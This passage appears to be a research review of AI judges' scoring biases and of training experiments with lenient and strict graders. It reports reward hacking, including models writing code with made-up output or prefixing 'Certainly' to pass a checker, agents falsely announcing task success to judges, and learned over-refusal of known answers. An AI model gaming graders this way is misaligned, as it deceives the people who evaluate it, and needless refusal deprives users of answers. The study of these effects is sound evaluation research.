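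Errors in the human scores could create this pattern by themselves, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose several essays all deserve 500, but by chance people give some 400 and others 600. A perfect judge would give them all 500, so it would seem 100 points too lenient on the essays people scored 400 and 100 points too severe on those they scored 600.

The English essays allow a better test because two people marked each one. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's marks, then compared the judges with the second rater. If the first rater had marked an essay too low by chance, the second had no reason to make the same mistake, so an accurate judge would no longer look lenient.

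The pattern held on two of the four tasks, where all 11 judges became harsher as quality rose. The median slope was −0.72 on the task whose scale spanned 5 points and −3.28 on the one whose scale spanned 12. The pattern was absent on the third task and reversed on the fourth, a long narrative. Sunkavalli therefore treats the figures from the Portuguese essays as upper limits.

Even the two positive results don't prove that the judges overuse the middle of the scale (central tendency). A judge might spread its marks as widely as people do but reward different qualities. If its marks have a correlation of 0.5 with people's marks, essays that people place one standard deviation above the mean will average only half a standard deviation above the mean on the judge's scale. The judge will then also look harsh on the essays that people like best. In training, either cause would weaken the reward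 for qualities that people value, but stretching the judge's scale could correct only central tendency.

### Signs of central tendency

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier, more direct reports of central tendency, in which language models avoided extreme scores when judging summaries, dialogue and other text. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared the distributions of human and AI scores on two sets of tasks and found one judge that favoured 4, which on a five-point scale would look more like leniency than central tendency.

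Jiao and colleagues found more evidence of central tendency in the human raters than in most of the models. The two examiners' overall marks had infit values of 0.58 and 0.60, which the researchers interpret as slight central tendency. Most of the models had values nearer to 1 or above it. But Jin and Eckes's simulations showed that low infit is an unreliable sign of central tendency, and it may just mean that the examiners marked very consistently.

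*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* used a different measure on seven judges. For each judge, it estimated the difference in quality between a typical piece of work given the highest score and a typical piece given the lowest, then divided that by the same difference for human raters. A ratio above 1 means the judge reserves its highest and lowest scores for more extreme work than human raters do. Nearly all the judges had ratios above 1 on nearly all the tasks. For the fluency of news summaries, the ratios ranged from 1.33 to 2.29.

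The human raters may be responsible for some of that result. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* reported that most of their fluency marks in SummEval were 5 out of 5, so a typical summary with the top mark was only ordinary. That narrows the human range and raises every judge's ratio, even if the judge uses the scale sensibly. The ratios were closer to 1 for the coherence of chatbot answers in HelpSteer2, from 1.03 to 1.48.

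The hate-speech ratings show the opposite of central tendency on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the thresholds for these questions were in no consistent order, rather than widely spaced. Suppose a scale has three answers and thresholds of 1 and −1, the reverse of the normal order. A rater of average severity would then give a comment of average hatefulness the middle answer only 16% of the time and each of the others 42%. The middle answer is never the most likely one on such a scale, so raters mostly choose one end or the other.

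The models still agreed with each other on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. The five answer options may offer more distinctions than the question can support, for people as well as models. Other questions, including those about respect and sentiment, had thresholds in the right order. A judge can therefore use a scale properly for one question and poorly for another, even within a single reply.

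### Halo, and a result that reversed

Before collecting data, Sunkavalli predicted that AI judges would show more halo than trained human raters. The correlation between residuals on different criteria averaged 0.26 for the AI judges on the Portuguese essays, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49, and 0.15 for trained raters on two of the English tasks. The difference slightly exceeded Sunkavalli's threshold of 0.10, so the prediction seemed correct.

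But the comparison was weak because the AI judges and the human raters had marked different essays on different criteria. The human figures also differed greatly between the two English tasks, close to zero on one and 0.26 on the other. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges mark the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters and fitted one Rasch model to all the raters for each task.

This time the two people showed more halo than the median judge. On one task, the residual correlation was 0.19 for the median judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the people. On the other, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people. No judge's correlation exceeded the higher of the two human figures on either task.

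The human figures rose from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, even though the human marks were the same and only the statistical model had changed. This is probably because 11 judges outweighed two people in the estimate of each essay's quality. If a person liked an essay more than the judges did, all of that person's marks would be higher than the model predicted. The residuals would then be correlated even if the person had considered each criterion separately.

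The reversed result is therefore no more certain than the original. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and says the second test might never have happened if the first had failed. Comparisons of halo across studies mean little unless the raters marked the same work on the same criteria and the researchers estimated its quality in the same way.

The hate-speech study offers some indirect evidence against a strong halo effect. A rater with a halo effect, as Jin and Chiu define it, would make all the questions look equally difficult. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' ratings alone, the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were further apart in difficulty than for people. The models seem to have distinguished between these questions more sharply than the human raters did, although they answered all ten in one reply.

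Asking about each criterion separately can still change the results. It roughly halved the residual correlations in Sunkavalli's test. In Sachdeva and Boudol's test, it had little effect on most models' severity but moved MiniMax M2.5's from −0.40 to −1.03 logits.

### Changes between versions and prompts

An AI judge's scoring can change as soon as its provider releases a new version, whereas a human examiner's may drift over months. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. A positive number means the newer model gave higher scores.

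| Change of judge | Shift in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain, even allowing for the number of comparisons, but they had no common direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years of equally good essays, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points.

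Weighted kappa clearly changed for four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would change but kappa would not. The result for the Llama pair was uncertain. A developer who monitors kappa would probably notice a large change in the judge, but would not know whether it had become stricter or more lenient.

The audit can't separate the effect of a new model from the effect of the software and hardware that Amazon's cloud platform used to run it. The platform also withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so that judge has no English results. A developer using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in a training run would have had to switch judges, which could change which answers pass a fixed score cutoff.

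Small changes to the instructions can also alter a judge's severity. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring guide, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed almost the same, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89. Rewording the English guide changed the order more, with a correlation of 0.56. A finding that one judge is stricter than another on the English essays therefore applies only to the wording used.

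Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their questions, so the models answered the one about genocide first. Most models became more reluctant to call comments hateful. The effect was significant for the four least capable of the nine models, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by 24% to 46%. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* made even smaller changes, adding typos and line breaks or replacing a few words with synonyms. When judging text, larger models were generally steadier than smaller ones from the same family, but none was stable on every criterion.

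Random variation was a smaller problem. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from a setting that makes the models' output more random. Turning it off changed each judge's average severity by no more than 9 points.

Repeatable scores were not necessarily accurate. On three of the four English tasks, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained raters.

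### Errors that judges share

Correcting each judge's severity would leave a good deal of disagreement. In Sunkavalli's analysis of the Portuguese essays, disagreements between judges about particular essays made up 14.3% of the variance in scores, almost as much as differences in overall severity. A panel can average out such errors only if its members make different mistakes.

In the hate-speech ratings, the models' agreement with each other was a misleading guide to their agreement with people. The models agreed with each other more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions. Their second-highest agreement was on whether a comment was hate speech (alpha of 0.86), but this was also the question on which they agreed least with the median human answer (average weighted kappa of 0.70).

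The models nevertheless ranked the comments much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the hate-speech scores from the human scale and those from a scale fitted only to the models. Cong and colleagues' models did much worse on news summaries, with a corresponding correlation of 0.37. Their judges were far smaller, with at most 14 billion parameters, and people disagree about what makes a good summary. The closer match with experts suggests that the human panel was also part of the problem.

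Cong and colleagues also tested whether the same summaries are hard to mark for people and AI judges. For each combination of summary and criterion, such as coherence, they averaged the size of the residuals. A large average means that the marks remained scattered after the statistical model had adjusted for severity and overall quality. Across 6,400 combinations, the correlation between the averages for people and those for AI judges was only 0.15.

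For factual consistency, 75% of summaries counted as hard for the models and 51% as hard for people, but for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking a summary against its source may be difficult for a small model, while people may have more varied ideas of what makes a text coherent. The low correlation partly reflects noise, since only eight people marked each summary. Still, disagreement among AI judges seems a poor guide to where people would disagree.

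Judges may also share a bias with the models they assess. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 language models answer questionnaires about their own behaviour, then had people and three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate samples of what the models wrote. No judge rated models from its own company.

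One of the five traits the questionnaire measured was responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user, engaging with the request and structuring the answer well. On this trait, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges' ratings and the human ratings correlated at 0.59. If a single shared trait explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between the self-descriptions and the human ratings should have been at least 0.31 (0.53 × 0.59).

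One explanation is that the judges' ratings and the self-descriptions reflect an idea of a good assistant that human raters don't share. Length and formatting don't seem to be responsible, because the link between judges and self-descriptions remained after Contreras adjusted for them. Simple features did affect the judges' ratings of verbosity, which had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

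The evidence for a shared bias is weak. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely significant (p = 0.042), even without adjusting for the five traits examined, and the other four traits showed no clear link between self-descriptions and the judges' ratings. The human ratings were also less reliable, partly because people rated only 300 of the 2,500 samples. Correcting for unreliability raises 0.18 to 0.26. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a single shared trait, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

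If the bias is real, neither adding judges nor fitting a Rasch model to their scores would reveal it, because the whole panel would share it. A policy trained on those scores could learn to sound more like what language models rate as a helpful assistant without becoming more helpful to people.

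## Leniency in pass-or-fail judging

Most AI judges mark essays more harshly than people do, but they often accept answers too easily when the only choice is to accept or reject.

Two rates describe a pass-or-fail judge. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the judge reports a pass rate of

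$$p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, so its TNR is 25%. If half the answers are correct, it passes 85.5% of all answers. If 92.5% are correct, it passes 94.4%, which is close to the true rate because there are few wrong answers to let through. Its verdicts are also right more often in the second case, 91% of the time compared with 60.5% in the first.

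A judge that accepted 85.5% of answers at random would report the same pass rate on the first set, but its fault would be different. Signal detection theory separates the two faults. It assumes that each answer makes a stronger or weaker impression on the judge, that correct answers make a stronger one on average, and that the judge accepts every answer above a threshold. If the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, then

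$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{TNR}) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TNR}) - z(\text{TPR})\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on the normal curve. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and it is negative for a lenient judge.

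The random judge has a $d'$ of 0, so no threshold would make it useful. The lenient judge has a $d'$ of 1.08 and a $c$ of −1.21. If its threshold were at the midpoint, it would accept 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones.

Thakur and colleagues used a simpler model in their 2024 paper *Judging the Judges*, where the judges compared trivia answers with reference answers. In this model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise accepts the answer with probability $P_+$, so a $P_+$ above 0.5 means that the judge leans towards acceptance in those remaining cases. Seven of the eight judges with published estimates had a $P_+$ between 0.69 and 0.99. Llama-3 70B, one of the best, had a $P_c$ of 0.87 and a $P_+$ of 0.90, which implies that it accepted about 99% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones.

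Under this model, a judge makes more false rejections than false acceptances whenever the share of correct answers is higher than $P_+$. GPT-4 Turbo's $P_+$ was 0.69, so on a set with 80% correct answers most of its errors would be false rejections, even though it leans towards acceptance. This may be why Thakur and colleagues found more false rejections than false acceptances among their best judges. Counts of each kind of error are a poor measure of leniency unless they are compared with the numbers of correct and wrong answers.

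### The agreeableness study

The rates in the worked example come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which the researchers call agreeableness bias.

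Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the experts about 92.5% of the time, which is why high agreement hid the bias.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest. Its $d'$ is 1.07, almost the same as for a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. It seems to have caught more errors because its threshold for accepting feedback was higher, rather than because it was better at telling good feedback from bad.

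A higher threshold can make the reported pass rate less accurate when most answers are good. If 92.5% of feedback is valid, a judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rates would report 81%, which is further off than the lenient judge's 94.4%. Jain and colleagues found that judges generally overestimated quality, but the largest error by any single judge was an underestimate. That judge rated 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus as valid, while experts rated 92.8% as valid.

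Moving thresholds would not have corrected every error, because all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. These shared misses also limit remedies that combine the judges' votes, such as the minority veto that Jain and colleagues propose.

### Judges of computer-use agents

More recent judges show a similar bias when they assess agents that operate software by clicking and typing. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of such agents working on websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Each judge saw the last five screenshots, along with the agent's actions and written reasoning, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people labelled every record, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

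Across all the judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Failures made up 57% of the records, so equal error rates on failures and successes would have produced a ratio of only 1.3 to one.

Sun and colleagues also put together a set of 284 hard cases, mostly records that the human annotators had disagreed on. The table shows five of the judges.

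| Judge | Successes accepted, all records | Failures rejected, all records | Successes accepted, hard cases | Failures rejected, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

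Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of the few strict judges, which reject successes more readily than they accept failures. Qwen3-VL-30B is at the lenient extreme. On the full set, it accepts far more successes than failures, so a higher threshold would help. On the hard cases, it accepts 98.8% of successes and 98.5% of failures, and changing the threshold would not help because it can hardly tell them apart.

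Sun and colleagues then trained judges of their own. Their training changed a 9-billion-parameter model from accepting 98.9% of successes and rejecting 59.9% of failures to rates of 86.6% and 86.0%. Its $d'$ was about 2.5 before training and 2.2 afterwards, so the gain came from a higher threshold. (The earlier figure is imprecise, because the untrained model wrongly rejected only about five successes.)

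The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of what it had done. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than changed when the same judge was run twice with some randomness. An agent that wrongly announces success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show otherwise. But the text also contains real evidence, such as what the agent typed, so this test doesn't show how many false acceptances the agents' claims caused.

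In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges saw each answer once alone and once with a plausible explanation supporting it, which isolated the effect of the explanation.

A plain explanation reduced the judges' average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers, and from 23.3% to 12.6% for correct ones. Their threshold for accepting an answer loosened by 0.39 standard deviations, while their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Because the judges also accepted more correct answers, overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

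Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain explanations. Generic text with no information about the answer made judges slightly stricter, so the effect seems to depend on specific support for the answer, not just on extra words. The effect appeared in 12 of the 14 judges, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, though Luna did show it on a second dataset.

### Why the same models are harsh on essays

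Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of Sunkavalli's 12 judges on the Portuguese essays, but in the agent study it wrongly accepted about 114 failures and wrongly rejected only about 11 successes. The same model was severe in one setting and lenient in the other, so the choice of model can't fully explain the conflict.

AI judges can still be harsh when essays are graded against a pass mark. When Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 for the Portuguese essays, Nova Lite, one of the harsher judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. On one of the English tasks, the median judge wrongly failed 66% of all essays, compared with 4% for a trained human rater.

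Those judges had given scores and might have behaved differently if asked for a pass-or-fail verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested the same three language models on both tasks. On six of seven datasets with graded scales, all three gave lower average scores than people did. On the two pass-or-fail datasets, the direction of their errors varied.

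| Judge | Chemistry: unmet criteria passed | Chemistry: met criteria failed | Medical chats: unmet criteria passed | Medical chats: met criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.1% | 16.8% | 17.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.1% | 25.9% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.4% | 14.2% | 23.9% | 23.4% |

Luna was lenient on chemistry answers and severe on medical ones, though both tasks required a yes-or-no verdict. Graded scales may still make judges more severe, since the results on them were more consistent, but the graded and pass-or-fail datasets also contained different work, which could explain the difference.

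The wording of the prompt can change a judge's threshold, sometimes by a lot. *UDHRBench* (2026) asked judges whether models' answers respected human rights. With one short prompt, the Arabic language model Fanar missed 20 violations for every compliant answer it wrongly flagged. Adding examples to the prompt reduced that ratio to about five to one. ChatGPT made the opposite error more often with every prompt, and examples reduced its imbalance too.

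Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check 600 answers to very difficult questions against reference answers. Detailed prompts reduced the share of errors that were false acceptances by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. These changes involve few verdicts, because the judges were 96.5% accurate on average. That leaves about 21 errors each, so a change of 28.9 points is roughly six verdicts. The study also treated the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, which would hide any leniency they shared.

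A better prompt can also help a judge tell met criteria from unmet ones. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. Adding definitions of "met" and "unmet" to the prompt cut the share of unmet chemistry criteria it passed from 61.1% to 34.9%, while it still failed about 10% of the met ones. The definitions made almost no difference on the medical chats.

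The prompts probably don't explain the harsh marking of graded work in that study. The language models' instructions were to choose the lower level when a piece of work contradicted itself, which could have made them stricter. But Jev never received those instructions, and it also scored work too low on the same six datasets.

A judge can look severe because the human labels cover fewer faults than the judge was asked to find. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded only whether an answer repeated a planted false claim, while the judges looked for any factual error. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 were real errors other than the planted claim, two were mistakes in the labels and one was unclear.

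Something similar may happen with essays. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, 36.3% of the human marks for learners' essays were in the top two of five levels, compared with no more than 4.2% of the marks from any of the three language models. The researchers suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but they have not tested this. Sunkavalli's two trained raters were almost equally severe, so one unusually generous rater is an unlikely explanation, though the two could still have shared a convention.

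The agent study used an unusually strict reference. Sun and colleagues counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked it through the software. This could make the judges look lenient, although the judges' instructions included the same rule. The judges also passed too many failed attempts on desktop tasks from another benchmark, where other researchers' programs checked the results. The choice of reference probably widens the gap between the essay and agent results, but nobody has measured by how much.

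Some errors are harder to see than others, and this explanation best fits judges' failures to reject wrong answers. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B caught 98% and 97% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% and 23% of incomplete answers. In the agent study, judges missed planning failures, which were visible in the text, less often than failures they could detect only by reading the screen.

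In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were false acceptances. The judges also sometimes rejected correct mathematical solutions because of unusual notation or methods.

Most of an essay's faults are visible in the text, so a judge that notices every spelling mistake and weak paragraph may deduct more for them than a person would. The same judge may accept a failed computer task because nothing in the agent's report looks wrong. This would account for both results, but it is still an inference because no study has varied how easy the same error is to see while keeping the task, scale and human reference fixed.

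Pass-or-fail studies usually report results for wrong answers separately, while an average essay score combines weak and strong work. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites an earlier study of psychology essays in which machine marks were more lenient than instructors' on weak work and harsher on strong work. A judge with this pattern could look lenient simply because a test focused on bad answers. This can explain only part of the conflict, because Sunkavalli's judges showed the pattern on just two of the four English tasks but were harsher than people on all four.

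### What a model could learn from these errors

None of these studies used a judge's verdicts to train the model or agent being judged. Sun and colleagues trained only judges. The error rates come from fixed sets of answers, while a model in training would change its answers in response to the verdicts.

The effect on training would depend on which wrong answers the judge accepts. If it accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, regardless of what the wrong ones look like, training would still push towards correct answers, but more weakly than with an accurate judge.

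The judges in Cai and colleagues' study would give a model a second way to earn reward, which is to explain its wrong answers. Without explanations, they accepted correct answers 19.1 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Adding a plain explanation to a wrong answer raised its acceptance rate by 12.7 points, about two thirds as much. A model trained on such verdicts might become more accurate or might just learn to justify its mistakes, depending partly on which was easier. Error rates on fixed answers can't show which is easier for a model to learn.

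## Training experiments with lenient and strict graders

To find out what a model learns from a grader's errors, researchers have to change only the grader and compare the resulting models. Yue and Vance did this in 814 training runs.

Yue and Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The rewards were 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions, and they tested the trained model on about 750 others.

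Most of the graders were open language models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They received the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. The answer passed if this probability was above a threshold, so Yue and Vance could make a grader stricter by raising the threshold, without changing how it ranked the answers. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, a trivia dataset, as they made a Qwen grader stricter. The last column gives the share of capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that Llama could name before training and refused to name afterwards.

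| Grader | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | – | 79% | 11% | 10% | 2% |
| Judge, default setting | 0.50 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 0.80 | 68% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| Judge, accepting 50% of answers | 0.94 | 50% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| Judge, accepting 35% of answers | 0.98 | 38% | under 1% | 61% | 98% |

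### What lenient judges taught

At the default setting, the judge accepted 87% of Llama's right answers and 49% of its wrong ones. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever Llama had more than about a 3% chance of being right, and Llama learned to answer almost every question. It gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for the model trained on the answer key. For Qwen, the corresponding figures were 31 and 10.

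Llama mostly failed to improve when trained with the lenient grader. When Yue and Vance rescored the answers against the ground truth, the leniently trained model earned 81.7 points out of 100, about the same as before training (80.7). The model trained on the answer key earned 83.7.

The models did learn some specific wrong answers from their judges, but this mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its feedback 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance saw the same thing with a grader that accepted a fixed, randomly chosen 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of its model's wrong answers to training questions, because the model had memorised the accepted ones, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions.

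The KL penalty may have limited the damage. Without it, two Llama runs with the lenient judge got 38.6% of new questions right, down from 74.9% before training, although two Qwen runs did not get worse. In another run without the penalty, a model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

Yue and Vance tried to teach abstention without a stricter threshold by giving a reward of 0.85 for "I don't know". With the lenient judge, Llama still abstained on only 5% of new questions and got 26% wrong. With the answer key and the same reward, it abstained on 15% and got 16% wrong.

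### What strict judges taught

At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so even a perfect judge that accepted only 35% would have rejected 58% of the right answers, though the acceptance rate does not determine which ones.

Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama got twelve right, and the judge rejected eleven of those. Yue and Vance then asked the trained model about 270 other former states. It refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals it could name before training. One of these was Rome, for the Roman Empire, which it had given in all 32 attempts before training. It refused to name only 1% of the capitals of present-day countries.

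The judge had rated many of the rejected answers as probably right. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold for accepting an answer was 98%. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from a Mistral-family judge. They then set the twelve verdicts by hand and left everything else unchanged.

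| Right answers rejected, out of the twelve | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With none of the twelve rejected, Llama refused 9% of the capitals in one run and 54% in the other. But every run with all twelve rejected had more refusals than any run with none rejected.

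The same test also worked with a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals of former states when this grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them. Across all new questions, it abstained on only 8% and 6%, respectively. Matching a judge's overall pass rate to the true rate therefore doesn't prevent this kind of damage.

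Strictness alone explains some of the refusals. In one control, Yue and Vance graded with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, and compared models that abstained equally often. Llama refused to name 50% of the former-state capitals it knew after random rejections, and 89–98% after training with the four judges they tested at the strictest setting. For Qwen, the figures were 19% and 53–82%.

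Other controls changed which questions were rejected but kept the number about the same. The results for Llama show how much the choice of questions mattered.

| Right answers the grader rejected | New questions refused | Former-state capitals refused | Present-day capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones as the Mistral judge | 68% | 96% | 5% |
| The same number, chosen regardless of content | 76% | 95% | 60% |
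| Whole kinds of question, but none about capitals | 72% | 0% | 0% |

General severity mainly affected how often the models abstained, while differential severity affected which questions they stopped answering. Per 100 new questions, models trained by strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew, and models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6 at the same rate of abstention. A developer who tracked only accuracy and abstention would not notice that one group of models had stopped answering questions about former states.

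The gaps between different kinds of questions were also wider in the trained models than in their judges. A judge from the OLMo family rejected 46% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of present-day countries and 84% of those about the capitals of former states. The model trained on that judge's feedback refused 5% of the questions in the first group and 89% in the second.

A judge's severity spreads to new questions only if the model can recognise the kind of question. Yue and Vance built a grader that rejected 80% of right answers on eight kinds of question, such as those about a person's occupation or a film's director, and 20% on the rest. Between 77% and 87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones. When the grader instead applied the 80% rate to a random half of the questions of every kind, almost none of the effect carried over. Leniency towards recognisable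 questions can spread too. In another dataset, models trained with different judges answered more of the new questions on which only their own judge would have accepted a wrong answer.

A jury did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states. After training on these votes, Qwen refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Llama refused to give 95%.

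Models trained with a better-informed judge, either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or one that saw the reference answer, refused none of the questions about these capitals when the judge used its default threshold. Yue and Vance also used each model's untrained version as the grader. They sampled 32 answers to each question and accepted the most common one if at least 20 agreed. The resulting models refused only 9–11% of the questions about capitals and, on average, scored within 0.2 points of those trained on the answer key. This method worked less well where the untrained model was confident but often wrong.

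General severity can also lead a model to stop answering. On NQ-open, another trivia dataset, the answer key itself rejected 37–39% of right answers because their wording did not match. The rejections affected all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model refusing every question. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all earn 0.5, and the equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites other work in which a fixed three-level reward made excessive abstention early in training permanent.

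Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers, and most comparisons rest on two to six runs. They also tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so they could not tell whether a similar effect would occur in that task. Results at moderate strictness were also unstable. When the judge passed the same share of answers as the answer key, individual Llama runs refused between 10% and 68% of the questions about former-state capitals.

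### Errors a model can exploit

If a grader's errors are random, leniency and severity have much the same effect in theory. A right answer earns the true-positive rate (TPR) on average, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers the grader accepts. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever the two have in common, so, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, the strength of the training signal depends on

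$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

$J$ is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A lenient judge that accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones has the same $J$, 0.21, as a severe judge that accepts 25% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that training can work if $J$ is positive but stalls or makes the model worse if it is not. In its experiments, however, a high rate of false acceptances often did more damage than a high rate of false rejections at the same $J$.

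The pattern of a grader's errors can matter more than their rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a perfect checker, then repeated the training with various faults added to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers that used a common mathematical format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format and then improved normally.

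False acceptances did more lasting harm. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write code and make up its output instead of doing the sum.

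This seems to contradict Yue and Vance, whose severe judges did more lasting damage than their lenient ones. The results probably differ because the models had different ways of earning reward. In the arithmetic experiment, a model could avoid a false rejection by changing its format and still give the right answer. A model whose judge rejected the correct capital could only give a wrong one or abstain, and abstaining earned a reward of 0.5. Likewise, "Certainly" works on every question, whereas a wrong trivia answer that passes works only on its own question.

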